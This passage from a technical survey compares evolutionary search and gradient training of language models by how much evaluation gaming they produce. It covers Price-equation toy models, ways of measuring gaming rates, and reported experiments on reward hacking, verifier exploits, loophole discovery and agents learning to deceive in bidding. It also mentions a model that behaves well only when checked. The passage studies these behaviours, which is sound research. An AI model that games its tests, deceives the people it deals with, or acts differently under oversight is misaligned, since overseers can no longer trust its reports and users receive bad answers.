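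Selection strength is predicted to have no effect on how fast neutral traits fade, but the correspondence, within its limits, implies that the result depends on how networks are compared. The random movement in each weight has variance σ² per step for any finite β, and stronger selection needs fewer steps to make the same progress. If τ is the number of steps times the learning rate, the accumulated random movement in each weight has variance 2τ/β, so doubling β halves the variance at a given τ. Comparing networks after equal numbers of generations would therefore show no effect of selection strength on a neutral trait, while comparing them at equal scores would show stronger selection preserving more of it.

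Even with small mutations, the two processes can give different results in the long run. Gradient descent stops at the bottom of whichever valley it enters, while mutation at a finite β keeps changing the weights and eventually visits each setting with a probability proportional to exp(−βU). The network can then spend more time in a broad region of fairly low loss than in a deeper but very narrow one, much as selection can favour a broad peak over a taller, narrower one.

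### The Price equation

The Price equation extends the comparison to populations. Let z be any trait that can be measured in each model, such as its gaming rate, and let w be a model's relative fitness, meaning its number of offspring divided by the population's average. Then

change in the average of z = Cov(w, z) + E(w · Δz)

The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive when models with more of the trait leave more offspring. The second term is the average change from parent to child, Δz, weighted by each parent's number of offspring.

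For example, suppose four models have gaming rates of 0, 0, 0.4 and 0.4 and relative fitnesses of 0.8, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.2. Their average gaming rate is 0.2 before selection and 0.24 when weighted by fitness, so the covariance between fitness and gaming rate is 0.04. If mutation also makes every child's gaming rate 0.01 lower than its parent's, the total change in the average is +0.03.

Frank (2025) stresses in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* that the Price equation describes change without assuming anything about its causes. It therefore can't be wrong, but it also can't be used to predict anything until someone works out the covariance.

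For a population of networks, the covariance is easy to work out if all the networks lie in a small cloud around one setting of the weights. Suppose the cloud is isotropic, meaning that every weight varies independently with the same variance σ². Close to the centre, both the score f and the trait z change in a straight line with the weights:

f ≈ f₀ + ∇f · ε and z ≈ z₀ + ∇z · ε

Here ε is a network's distance from the centre, and ∇f and ∇z are the gradients of the score and the trait. Since the noise in different weights is independent, only the products for the same weight remain on average, and

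Cov(f, z) = σ² · (∇f · ∇z)

The inner product ∇f · ∇z multiplies the two slopes for each weight and adds up the results. If models reproduce by the softmax rule, their relative fitness is about 1 + β(f − average f), so selection changes the trait by βσ² · (∇f · ∇z) in one generation. A gradient-ascent step of size α moves the weights by α∇f, so it changes the trait by α · (∇f · ∇z). The two changes are equal when α = βσ². The Metropolis rule gave half this rate because it accepts large and small improvements alike, while softmax gives more offspring to the larger ones.

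Gradient descent and mutation with selection both raise a trait if its gradient has a positive inner product with the score's gradient, and lower it if the inner product is negative. If the inner product is zero, the trait is neutral, at least for very small changes.

The agreement between selection and gradient descent need not last, because selection uses up the variation it works on. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris uses the Price equation to derive a version of Fisher's fundamental theorem. It states that, without mutation, average fitness rises each generation by the variance in fitness divided by the average fitness. The rise stops once all the remaining models are equally fit. Gradient training doesn't depend on variation among models, so it continues as long as the gradient of the score is not zero.

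### How the supply of variation changes the amount of gaming

Real populations rarely vary equally in all directions. Frank handles this by multiplying the gradient by a matrix, M, which he calls the metric. In natural selection, M holds the variances and covariances of the traits. In Newton's method of optimisation, it depends on the curvature of the score. In Adam, an optimiser often used to train neural networks, it rescales each weight's step using the size of recent gradients. In all three, M determines how far a given slope moves each trait or weight.

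A network with two weights is enough to show why this matters for gaming. Let its score be

score = θ₁ + 2θ₂

where raising θ₁ improves the work and raising θ₂ games the test. The gradient is (1, 2), so plain gradient ascent raises θ₂ twice as fast as θ₁. For each unit that θ₁ rises, the score gains 1 from honest improvement and 2 × 2 = 4 from gaming. Gaming therefore supplies 80% of the gain. Small isotropic mutations with selection give the same 80%.

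Whitelam and colleagues show that when mutation variance differs between weights, each weight gets its own learning rate, βσᵢ²/2. If mutations in θ₂ have only a tenth of the variance of mutations in θ₁, θ₂ rises by 0.2 for each unit of θ₁, and gaming supplies 0.4 out of 1.4, or 29%. With an optimiser that takes equal steps in both weights, as Adam roughly does when slopes are steady, gaming supplies 2 out of 3, or 67%.

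| Method | Gaming's share of the score gain | Rise in θ₁ for 10 points | Rise in θ₂ for 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient ascent | 80% | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Isotropic mutation with selection | 80% | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Equal steps in both weights | 67% | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| A tenth of the mutation variance in θ₂ | 29% | 7.1 | 1.4 |

The two gradient methods differ from each other, and so do the two evolutionary ones. Plain gradient ascent can also produce the 29% result if the network's designer replaces θ₂ with 0.316 times a new weight and trains that weight instead. θ₂ then changes at a tenth of the old rate, since 0.316² = 0.1.

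A difference in gaming between an evolved network and a trained one is thus weak evidence about selection itself, unless the mutations and the optimiser have comparable geometry. The label "GRPO" isn't enough to establish whether they do. The GRPO runs in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, for instance, used AdamW, a version of Adam, with a limit on the length of the gradient.

### Behaviour that starts out rare

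A model often games only occasionally at first. Suppose gaming occurs with probability p and earns a reward of 1, while the alternative earns 0. Let a single weight θ set this probability through the sigmoid function, p = 1/(1 + exp(−θ)). A weight of −4.6 gives a probability of 1%, and a weight of 0 gives 50%.

In an evolutionary model, p is the gaming share of a population. The replicator equation, a standard tool of evolutionary game theory, makes a type's share grow in proportion to the share itself and to the type's advantage over the population average. The average reward here is p, so the advantage is 1 − p:

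dp/dt = p(1 − p)

The slope of the sigmoid is also p(1 − p), so this amounts to raising θ at a constant rate of 1. Raising p from 1% to 50% takes 4.6 units of time.

Plain policy gradient raises θ at a rate equal to the slope of the expected reward, which is p(1 − p). At a probability of 1%, this rate is about 0.01, a hundredth of the replicator's. Adding up the time needed at each value of θ gives about 108 units. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill et al., 2019) traces the delay to an extra factor of the action's own probability, which makes policy gradient learn slowly about actions the model rarely takes.

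Gradient methods can avoid the delay. Natural policy gradient divides the slope by a measure of how strongly the weight affects the output probabilities. For a sigmoid, that measure is p(1 − p), so the weight again rises at a rate of 1 and the time is again 4.6.

GRPO lies between these cases. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) shows that with right-or-wrong rewards and large groups, dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards makes GRPO maximize 2 · arcsin(√p) instead of p. In the sigmoid example, θ then rises at a rate of √(p(1 − p)), and the same change takes 19.7 units of time. If GRPO divided by the variance instead, it would maximize the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and the change would take 4.6 units.

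| Method | Time from 1% to 50% | Time from 0.1% to 50% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator selection or natural policy gradient | 4.6 | 6.9 | 1.5 |
| GRPO with large groups | 19.7 | 63 | 3.2 |
| Plain policy gradient | 108 | 1,013 | 9.4 |

The times depend on the learning rate, which an experimenter can raise, but the ratios in the last column don't. They predict how much longer gaming will take to emerge if it starts ten times rarer.

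With many prompts, the rescaling also changes which ones get the most weight. A formula in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) implies that GRPO gives a small rise in the pass rate about five times as much weight on a prompt with a 1% pass rate as on one with a 50% pass rate. Dr. GRPO, a variant that skips the division by the standard deviation, weights both equally. If only a few answers exploit a flaw in the test, the exploit should therefore become common sooner under GRPO than under Dr. GRPO.

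Selection on the weights of a network would also be slower than the replicator. Each mutated copy would have its own θ, and its score would be its expected reward. For small isotropic mutations, the covariance formula then gives the same slow start as plain policy gradient. The replicator is fast because it selects among complete alternatives that already exist, whereas small mutations change the probability of gaming only slightly. So an evolved network and a gradient-trained one could behave alike, and a toy model could mispredict both in the same way.

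The difference in speed also matters when the test changes partway through. Hennes and colleagues show this with matching pennies, a game where one player wins by choosing the same side of a coin as the other. The opponent plays heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest, and the learner has a third option that always loses. The learner's regret is how far it falls short of the best fixed choice. Under policy gradient, regret grew in proportion to the length of the game, because the learner had almost stopped playing tails and was slow to return to it. Under Hedge, an algorithm closely related to the replicator equation, regret stayed constant.

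The faster replicator-style update is noisier when a learner has to sample its actions. It must give extra weight to rarely sampled actions, so one lucky result from an action chosen 1% of the time can change the policy a lot. *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Morrill, Bowling and colleagues, 2022) shows that such updates have higher variance than ordinary policy gradient updates.

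### Honest and gaming answers that score the same

A harder case for the toy models is when honest work and gaming both pass the test. Suppose a model's answers start out as 20% honest passes, 1% gaming passes and 79% failures. Under the replicator equation, both kinds of passing answer have the same advantage, so their shares grow by the same factor. When failures have fallen to 1%, gaming has risen to 4.7% of answers.

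Suppose each kind of answer has its own logit, an adjustable number that sets its probability. Policy gradient, by contrast, changes each logit at a rate equal to the answer's probability times its advantage, so at first the honest logit rises 20 times as fast as the gaming one. Under the equations of Hennes and colleagues, gaming climbs to about 1.3%, then declines to about 0.3% by the time failures have fallen to 1%. GRPO's division by the standard deviation multiplies all three rates by the same number, so with large groups it changes the timing but not the end result.

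With the same evaluator and starting point, gaming grows to nearly five times its initial share under the replicator but falls to less than a third of it under policy gradient. If the starting shares of honest and gaming passes were swapped, policy gradient would favour gaming more than the replicator does. The calculation treats the three kinds of answer as separate, but in a real network they share weights, so learning one may make another more likely. Still, it gives a definite reason to expect the toy models to overpredict gaming where honest solutions are common and underpredict it where they are rare.

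### What a small group of answers misses

These calculations assume that the training method sees the true average of everything the model might do. In practice, GRPO sees only a handful of answers to each prompt. If a behaviour has probability p, the chance that a group of G independent answers contains it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)^G

which is about Gp when the behaviour is very rare, as *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) notes. A group of 8 answers contains a 1% behaviour only 7.7% of the time. A group of 64 contains it 47% of the time.

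*Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) gives an example in which a model must press coloured buttons in the right order. With one passcode, the model already succeeded in 60% of its attempts, and GRPO raised this to 100% within eight updates using groups of 16. With another, even groups of 256 contained no successes, and the success rate stayed at zero. GRPO might have learned the second passcode after one lucky attempt, but until one occurred, the reward gave it nothing to learn from. Mutating the weights has a similar difficulty, because a copy that never samples the right sequence gets no credit for being slightly closer to it.

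A rare behaviour can also lose ground while training seems to be going well. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often a group produces an update, because it contains both passes and failures, yet misses a rare kind of passing answer. If μ is the total probability of passing and τ is the probability of the rare kind, the chance is

(1 − τ)^G − (μ − τ)^G − (1 − μ)^G

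If a gaming behaviour appears in 1% of answers (τ = 1%) and μ is 50%, the chance of an update that misses the behaviour is 49% for groups of 2, about 92% for groups of 8, a common size, and 8% for groups of 256. The chance is lower for very small groups because both answers often get the same reward, which produces no update. It is lower for very large groups because they usually include the behaviour. An update that misses the behaviour can shift probability from the rare gaming answers to the passing answers in the group.

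In a simulation with 128,000 possible answers, 10,000 of them correct, Plyusov and colleagues found that at intermediate group sizes, the total probability of correct answers rose while many individual correct answers became less likely. They caution that the exact sizes don't carry over to language models, but their training results are consistent with the simulation. On a set of mathematics problems and a test of following instructions, models trained with groups of 8 did better than those trained with groups of 2 on single attempts, but worse when given 256 tries at each problem.

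This protects less against gaming when the same trick works on every prompt. The GRPO runs in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* used about 63 prompts per update with 8 answers each, or roughly 500 answers. If a trick that works on every prompt appears in 1% of answers, about five of those 500 will contain it, and learning it on one prompt can spread it to the others because all prompts share the same weights. If each prompt needs its own trick, the 7.7% limit applies to each prompt separately.

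### Where the score gives no direction

Evolution strategies (ES) follow the gradient on average, but they also move the weights in directions that have no effect on the score. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, by Hoy, Wang and Pan, explains that this movement builds up because ES divides the scores by their standard deviation, so the differences among the N copies always have the same typical size. If the copies' scores differ only by chance, ES magnifies those differences and still takes a full-sized step.

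On a completely flat score, the rescaled score Zᵢ has nothing to do with the noise εᵢ that produced copy i. Each weight then changes by α/N times a sum of random numbers weighted by the scores. The variance of that change is (α²/N²) · ΣZᵢ², and since the rescaling makes the squared scores add up to N, it equals α²/N. Steps in different rounds are independent, so their variances add. With d weights and T rounds, the expected squared length of the total movement is

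α²Td/N

In a flat direction, mutation and selection produce a random walk, whose typical distance from the starting point grows with the square root of the number of rounds. Idealised gradient descent doesn't move in that direction, because the slope is zero.

The formula has no adjustable constants, which makes it easy to test. With α = 0.00075, T = 100, N = 30 and a model of about 4 billion weights, the squared length is about 7,540 and the length is about 87. The measured value was 87.28. The experimenters then trained the same model on three more tasks for 100 rounds each:

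| Rounds of ES | Predicted length | Measured length under ES | Measured length under GRPO after the same tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 87 | 87.28 | 1.00 |
| 200 | 123 | 122.76 | 1.15 |
| 300 | 150 | 149.99 | 1.65 |
| 400 | 174 | 173.00 | 1.84 |

Such close agreement means that nearly all of the movement is random. If the score is linear, the systematic part of each ES step has length at most α, which adds up to no more than 0.075 over 100 rounds. This small part still accounts for the learning because it keeps pointing in the same direction, while the random steps mostly have little effect on the score.

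In longer tests of 500 rounds, the squared movement grew 3.6% more slowly than predicted in one model and 2.4% faster in another from a different family. The large weight matrices, which hold almost all the weights, followed the formula closely. The small sets of weights that rescale signals between layers departed from it, and many of them moved quickly at first and then levelled off, as one would expect if the score falls when they move too far.

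The theory is less exact for GRPO. Hoy, Wang and Pan treat GRPO as noiseless gradient descent, but the real runs sampled answers and used AdamW, which can enlarge weak, noisy gradients. GRPO's movement did level off within about 50 steps, so the idealisation captures the main contrast, but this levelling off doesn't show that the weights stayed still in every neutral direction.

For a hidden trait, a length of 87 is less drastic than it sounds. Spread over 4 billion weights, it amounts to a typical change of just 0.0014 in each. If a trait's strength changed in a straight line with the weights, random changes that small would largely cancel out. The danger comes from curvature. When a trait is near its peak, a move in almost any direction weakens it slightly, and these losses add up over billions of directions instead of cancelling. The expected change is then

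(α²T/2N) · (sum of the trait's curvatures over all weights)

with negative curvatures causing a loss. For a trait the score ignores, this loss depends on the step size, the number of rounds and the number of copies. With the other settings fixed, four times as many copies would cut it to a quarter, at four times the cost in evaluations per round.

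## How evaluation gaming is measured, and what happened where both kinds of search were run

The calculations so far assume the probability of gaming is known. In an experiment, researchers have to estimate it from a model's answers, and published studies have done this by counting quite different things.

### The gaming rate

Suppose the task is to write a program that squares a number, and the evaluator only checks that the input 2 gives 4. A program that multiplies its input by itself passes, and so does one that games the test by always returning 4. Testing the input 5 would tell them apart, because the first returns 25 and the second still returns 4.

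An audit item is a task of this kind that the experimenter keeps out of training. The experimenter works out in advance what correct behaviour looks like, what gaming looks like, and how to tell them apart. Then

gaming rate = audit items on which the model games / all audit items

The gaming rate is the fraction of all items on which the model games the evaluation, counting items it fails in some other way in the total. A model that games on 30 of 200 items, solves 120 and fails on the other 50 has a gaming rate of 15%. If the model answers each item several times, each item counts as the fraction of its answers in which the model games the evaluation.

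Leaving out the failures changes the figure to 30 out of 150, or 20%. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) distinguish the two measures in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. They study reinforcement learning in which an automatic check accepts or rejects each answer, and they define a hack as a wrong answer that the check accepts. The hack probability is the number of hacks divided by the number of all answers, and the hacked share is the number of hacks divided by the number of accepted answers.

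Gaming can become more common among all answers while its share of accepted answers falls. In the earlier example, where honest and gaming answers both pass, gaming at first becomes slightly more common under policy gradient. Honest passes grow much faster, reaching about 51% of answers by the time gaming peaks, so gaming's share of accepted answers drops from 4.8% to 2.5%. Under the replicator equation, gaming also becomes more common, but its share of accepted answers stays constant.

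Moya and colleagues also derive when the hacked share, q, grows under idealised gradient training. Let H, G and N be the directions in which the weights would have to move to make hacks, correct answers and rejected answers more likely (formally, the gradients of their log-probabilities). The hacked share grows if and only if

(H − G) · (G − N) + q · |H − G|² > 0

The part containing q is never negative and grows with q, so gaming can reinforce itself. The other part can be positive or negative. It is positive when the change that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours hacks over correct answers.

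If each kind of answer has its own logit, as in the earlier example, the first part equals −1 and |H − G|² equals 2. The condition then becomes q > 1/2, so gaming increases relative to honest work only if it already accounts for more than half of the passes. In a real network the answers share weights, so the threshold could be different.

Researchers cannot calculate any of these numbers from the training log alone, however detailed it is, and need correct labels from outside the training. Moya and colleagues prove that a run in which every accepted answer is right and a run in which some are wrong can leave identical records, because training uses only the score, not whether the answer is correct. The same holds for mutation and selection.

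The number of training runs usually limits precision more than the number of audit items. With 200 items and a gaming rate of 10%, the standard error is about 2 percentage points. But suppose a method produces four networks, three that never game and one that always does. The average rate is 25%, and thousands more audit items would not make it a better estimate of the gaming rate in a fifth run.

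### Score gaps, exploit counts and honest mistakes

One simple way to measure evaluation gaming is to subtract the true value from the measured score. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) calls this difference the proxy gap and warns that it depends on the scale. For example, an evaluator that adds 0.2 to every score creates a gap of 0.2, but it still ranks all answers correctly and so doesn't reward any wrong behaviour.

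The gap can also be zero even when a model is gaming the evaluation. If answers are either right or wrong, and the evaluator never rejects a right one, the gap equals the hack probability. But real checks do reject right answers, for instance because of their formatting. A model that gets 10% of its answers accepted by gaming and loses another 10% to such rejections has no gap. It is therefore safer to report the measured score, the true value and the gaming rate separately.

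Wahi describes a production system in which a revised prompt imitated the vocabulary that an AI judge tended to accept. The judge's pass rate for the model's stated reasons rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the system's precision in identifying defects stayed the same. This is good evidence of gaming, but the 57-point rise does not measure the rate of gaming, because some of the newly accepted reasons may have been sound all along and only worded in a way the judge tended to reject.

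The number of distinct exploits is a separate measure from the gaming rate. A network that hard-codes the expected output on every item uses one exploit and has a gaming rate of 100%, while one that uses twenty exploits, each on one item in a thousand, has a rate of 2%. The count helps someone repair the evaluator, since each exploit needs a fix, but it is a poor guide to how often a user will receive a bad answer.

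Ordinary mistakes are the hardest to distinguish from gaming. A program that doubles its input passes the test above, because twice 2 is also 4, but it wrongly returns 10 for the input 5. The model that wrote it may have exploited the test or misread the task. Moya and colleagues count every accepted wrong answer as a hack, so they don't have to decide which happened.

Comparing networks trained on different tests can show whether a wrong answer should count as gaming, which can't be determined from a single answer. Suppose doubling makes up 3% of answers before training and 40% after training on the flawed test, but only 1% after training on a test that also checks the input 5. The flaw must then have caused the rise, so doubling belongs in the gaming rate even though it began as a mistake.

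*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* shows this problem in practice. The agents wrote kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips, and tried to make them fast in an isolated timing test. The experimenters then put the kernels into the training programs of three real networks to see how much of the speedup survived. A speedup may vanish there because the kernel exploited the timing test, or because the larger program spends most of its time on something else. Under the same protocol, an agent designed by humans had a gaming rate of 39%. The line of agents started out worse than that, at 55%, and ended slightly better, at 32%.

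### Answers rewarded only for being short

The most direct comparison so far is an experiment by Qiu and colleagues. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B, an open language model with about 7 billion weights, to answer questions, using GRPO in some runs and ES in others. They rewarded the model only for short answers, whether or not the answers were correct.

Many GRPO setups subtract a penalty from the reward when the model drifts from its starting point. The usual measure of drift is the KL divergence, which takes the logarithm of how many times likelier each answer has become and averages it over the trained model's answers. If each of those answers had become twice as likely, the KL divergence would be 0.69. A penalty weight determines how much this drift lowers the reward. ES had no such penalty.

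Qiu and colleagues ran each setting four times, for 1,000 rounds. These are the settings whose average reward exceeded 0.85, with standard deviations across runs, from the revised version of February 2026:

| Method | KL penalty weight | Reward | KL divergence | Gaming seen in some runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0 | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 ± 0.614 | yes |
| GRPO | 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 ± 0.873 | yes |
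| GRPO | 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 | no |
| GRPO | 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.384 ± 1.187 | no |
| ES, σ = 0.001 | none | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 ± 0.096 | no |
| ES, σ = 0.0015 | none | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 | no |

With little or no penalty, GRPO sometimes produced networks that answered with a few nonsensical symbols instead of words. ES reached similar rewards and never did this.

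The average rewards are less comparable than they look because they exclude every run that gamed. The two GRPO rows with gaming therefore cover at most three runs each. The exclusion probably also explains why GRPO seems to have drifted less without a penalty than with one, since the runs that ended in nonsense are likely to have drifted furthest.

The results omit the number of gamed runs and the share of nonsensical answers within a gamed run, so they can't be used to calculate a gaming rate. Eight clean ES runs are also weak evidence that ES doesn't game. If ES gamed in a quarter of its runs, eight clean runs in a row would still happen 10% of the time. The evidence for the apparent threshold between penalty weights of 0.01 and 0.0167 is weaker still, because four clean runs would happen 32% of the time at the same gaming rate.

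The definition of gaming also matters, because a count of nonsense answers alone would leave out short answers in plain English that are wrong. These earn as much reward as short correct answers, and they fail the purpose of the task just as much as a string of symbols does.

ES was more consistent than GRPO from run to run, though the size of the difference depends on which settings are compared. Qiu and colleagues report that GRPO's standard deviation in reward was 15.5 times that of ES. That ratio matches the standard deviation of the most variable GRPO setting (0.062) divided by that of the least variable ES setting (0.004). Averaging the standard deviations within each method gives a ratio of about 9, which is still large.

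### Why ES might game less

Qiu and colleagues offer two explanations, and both depend on where the randomness enters. GRPO makes a random choice at every token, which is a word or piece of a word. If each token had a 0.1% chance of being a stray symbol, about 9.5% of 100-token answers would contain at least one. When a stray symbol happens to make an answer short, GRPO rewards it and makes it more likely. ES draws its noise once, before a perturbed copy starts to answer, so ES can reinforce nonsense only if the copy has a general tendency to write it.

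Their other explanation is that ES improves the average score of a whole cloud of perturbed networks. An exploit that works only at very precise weights adds little to that average. Suppose the exploit is a bell-shaped peak in the score with width w, that k directions in weight space affect it, and that the noise has size σ. Averaging over the noise multiplies the height of the peak by

[w² / (w² + σ²)]^(k/2)

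If w equals σ and ten directions matter, the factor is 1/32. An exploit with a score of 1 then contributes about 0.03, while an honest solution that scores 0.8 over a broad region still contributes nearly 0.8.

The arithmetic is sound, but it helps only if smaller changes to the weights break exploits than break honest solutions, and there is no general reason to expect that. Always returning 4 is simpler than squaring the input, and might well survive more damage to the weights. The nonsense in the conciseness task might be a fragile accident, or many nearby networks might also produce it. A researcher could test this with little compute by taking a network that GRPO had taught to write nonsense, adding noise of the size ES uses, and checking whether the reward collapses.

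Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that a related hypothesis, that noise in the weights smooths out a jagged reward, still needs direct evidence. But elsewhere they call ES "inherently less susceptible" to reward hacking than gradient-based methods. One task with eight tabulated ES runs is not enough evidence for such a general claim.

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of this result. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) extends the comparison to more datasets, but it focuses on the loss of existing abilities.

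*Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares the accuracy of ES and GRPO on mathematics and science questions after training with the same reward and equal computation. ES used 32 perturbed copies, and GRPO used groups of 8 answers. GRPO usually raised single-attempt accuracy more. With 16 or 32 attempts per question, ES was more likely on average to find at least one correct answer. In the easier of two training settings, GRPO did worse than the untrained model at both 16 and 32 attempts in 15 of 18 comparisons.

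These results concern correct answers, but if ES preserves unusual correct answers, it may also preserve unusual gaming answers. A network that games in 5% of its answers to every item has the same average gaming rate as one that always games on 5% of the items and never on the rest. Given 32 attempts at each item, however, the first network games at least once on 81% of items and the second on only 5%. A comparison of ES and GRPO should therefore report how gaming is spread across items as well as the average rate.

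### Loopholes found under one budget

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) compared reinforcement learning with an evolutionary method on a much broader kind of gaming. They built SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated institutions with written rules, such as a market or a health-care scheme. A language model proposes a strategy, and a simulator scores the outcome. In 32 of the simulations, the rules come from real regulations, without the amendments that later closed known loopholes. Another 20 contain planted loopholes, and the last 20 are versions of those set in invented worlds.

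The outcome measure is recall, the percentage of known loopholes that a method finds at least once. All methods could generate the same number of strategies:

| Method | What changes | Real regulations | Planted loopholes | Invented worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | weights | 61.25% | 51.95% | 52.10% |
| Evolutionary prompt search | prompt text | 53.44% | 52.39% | 59.49% |
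| Best-of-n sampling | nothing | 53.75% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Repeated prompting with feedback | prompt text | 42.81% | 46.46% | 50.92% |

Reinforcement learning did best on real regulations, beating evolutionary search by about 8 percentage points. It was also more precise, with 91% of its strategies matching a known loophole, compared with 79% for evolutionary search. The two methods were nearly equal on the planted loopholes, and reinforcement learning was 7 points behind in the invented worlds.

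Even those rankings depend on the training material. Liu and colleagues trained a model only on the real regulations and tested it on the other two sets. Its best version scored more than 15 points higher on those sets than a model trained directly on them with reinforcement learning. The choice of model matters too. Reinforcement learning with four other open models recovered between 46% and 52% of the real loopholes, less than evolutionary search recovered with the main model.

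Recall counts each loophole once, no matter how often it is found. After each round, the experimenters also turn exploited loopholes into new rules and add them to the prompt. A strategy that breaks these rules gets no reward, which pushes successful searches toward other loopholes. An ordinary flawed test keeps rewarding the same one. A method could therefore do well in SocioHack by exploring widely and still show a lower gaming rate than its rivals under a fixed evaluator.

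The evolutionary arm also evolved prompts rather than weights. A language model combined and mutated the prompts, and the weights of the model that followed them stayed frozen. Changing prompts can make different exploits possible than changing weights does, whether or not selection is involved.

### Best-of-n, reinforcement learning and the trouble with KL

Best-of-n sampling, about the simplest form of selection, draws n answers from a fixed model and returns the one with the highest score. It involves no inheritance, so it resembles one round of picking a founder in Eicher's simulation, with mutation left out.

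Gao, Schulman and Hilton compared best-of-n sampling with reinforcement learning in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large "gold" reward model, a network that rates answers, to represent the true value. They then trained smaller proxy models to imitate it and optimised language models to score well on a proxy. The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and later fell.

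They plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. Measured from its starting value, the gold score followed a different curve for each method:

best-of-n: gold score = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d · (a − b · ln d)

The coefficients a and b are fitted separately for each method and proxy. The gain from best-of-n peaks at d = a/2b and falls to zero at d = a/b. The gain from reinforcement learning peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and then declines more gradually, because a logarithm grows slowly.

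Gao, Schulman and Hilton warned that KL divergence is a poor measure of how much optimisation has taken place when the methods differ. Reinforcement learning had a much larger KL divergence for a similar improvement, and a model can change its wording a great deal without affecting either score. So if both curves are plotted on one graph, a lower curve doesn't show that its method games more at the same distance.

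KL divergence is only loosely linked to gaming. Wahi notes that the KL divergence for best-of-n is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.84 for n = 16. If an exploit appears in 1% of the original answers and always gets the top score, best-of-16 returns it 15% of the time. A trained model that changed only the probability of the exploit could raise it to about 55% with a KL divergence of 1.84. Another model could reach 1.84 just by adopting a new writing style, and its gaming rate would still be 1%.

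The choice of distance measure also matters in the conciseness experiment. Qiu and colleagues plot reward against KL divergence and find better trade-offs for ES, meaning that ES changed the model's answers less for a given reward. Measuring the distance between weights instead might favor GRPO, because in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* ES moved the weights nearly a hundred times as far as GRPO did. Neither distance can replace a count of gaming answers.

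Later work has also weakened the idea that optimising a flawed score always makes true value rise and then fall. According to Wahi's summary, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) analysed selection among sampled answers and found that, depending on the conditions, true value can keep improving, improve and then decline, decline from the start, or decline and then recover. Wahi also compares gaming through weights, selection and prompts in one mathematical framework, with a worked numerical example but no new model experiments. Wahi concludes that distance from the starting model cannot be used to rank methods by their vulnerability, which depends on where the evaluator's errors lie and whether a method can reach them.

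### "Evolution" by rewriting instructions

Some work on evolving AI agents has no gradient-trained counterpart. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had language models compete for contracts in 50 invented bidding scenarios. Each bidder had a private description of its real abilities, and a client model chose the winner based only on the bidders' public statements. An auditing model that could see the private descriptions counted false claims.

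Ying and colleagues use "evolution" to mean a single round of reflection, in which an agent reads the record of a bidding session, draws a lesson from it, and rewrites its own instructions. The method does not copy winners from a population or change the weights. The conclusion that deception is an "evolutionarily stable strategy" is therefore hard to justify. In game theory, a strategy is evolutionarily stable if a rare alternative cannot spread through a population in which nearly everyone uses that strategy, and testing this would require such a population.

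The results for agents without explicit permission to deceive, averaged here over the six models, changed as follows:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts won | 6% | 37% |
| Sessions with at least one false claim | 88% | 94% |
| Turns containing deception | 48% | 63% |

The share of sessions with a false claim had little room to rise. It was already at least 84% for every model before the model rewrote its instructions, because a single falsehood was enough to count the session. The share of deceptive turns is more informative, and it rose by 15 percentage points.

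But deception may not explain most of the rise in contracts won. When Ying and colleagues steered the reflection toward honesty, Gemini-2.5-Pro won every contract while deceiving in about 40% of its turns, down from 54% at the start. Agents can evidently learn to write more persuasive bids without deceiving more often. An experiment on gaming needs to track true value as well as success to separate the effects of deception and persuasion.

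### Which method games more

Only the conciseness experiment changed the weights in both arms and looked for gaming, and the gradient method produced more of it. The earlier experiment by Langlois and Everitt points the other way, because their evolution strategy learned to behave well only when checked and their table-based learners did not learn to do this. SocioHack gives a different ranking on each set of rules. These studies do not support a general claim that evolution produces more or less gaming than gradient training.

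The type of exploit may matter more than the type of search, because a KL penalty can stop only exploits that require the model to write very differently from the original model. The nonsense in the conciseness task was far from anything the original model would normally write, and a modest KL penalty suppressed it. The strategies in SocioHack are ordinary, fluent text, and in three of its simulations, Liu and colleagues found that a KL penalty barely reduced the number of loopholes that reinforcement learning discovered.

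None of these results test the toy models, because nobody derived a prediction from one before the runs. Testing one afterwards would also be difficult. For the conciseness task, a toy model would need the starting frequencies of nonsensical and sensible short answers as inputs, and the final gaming rate needed to check its prediction is missing.

Another obstacle to treating ES as a stand-in for evolution is that, according to *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (2026), ES can keep improving a network even when every perturbed copy scores worse than the network it came from. This happened with a language model learning Sudoku, another learning a number puzzle, and a small network with 60,000 weights that recognised handwritten digits.

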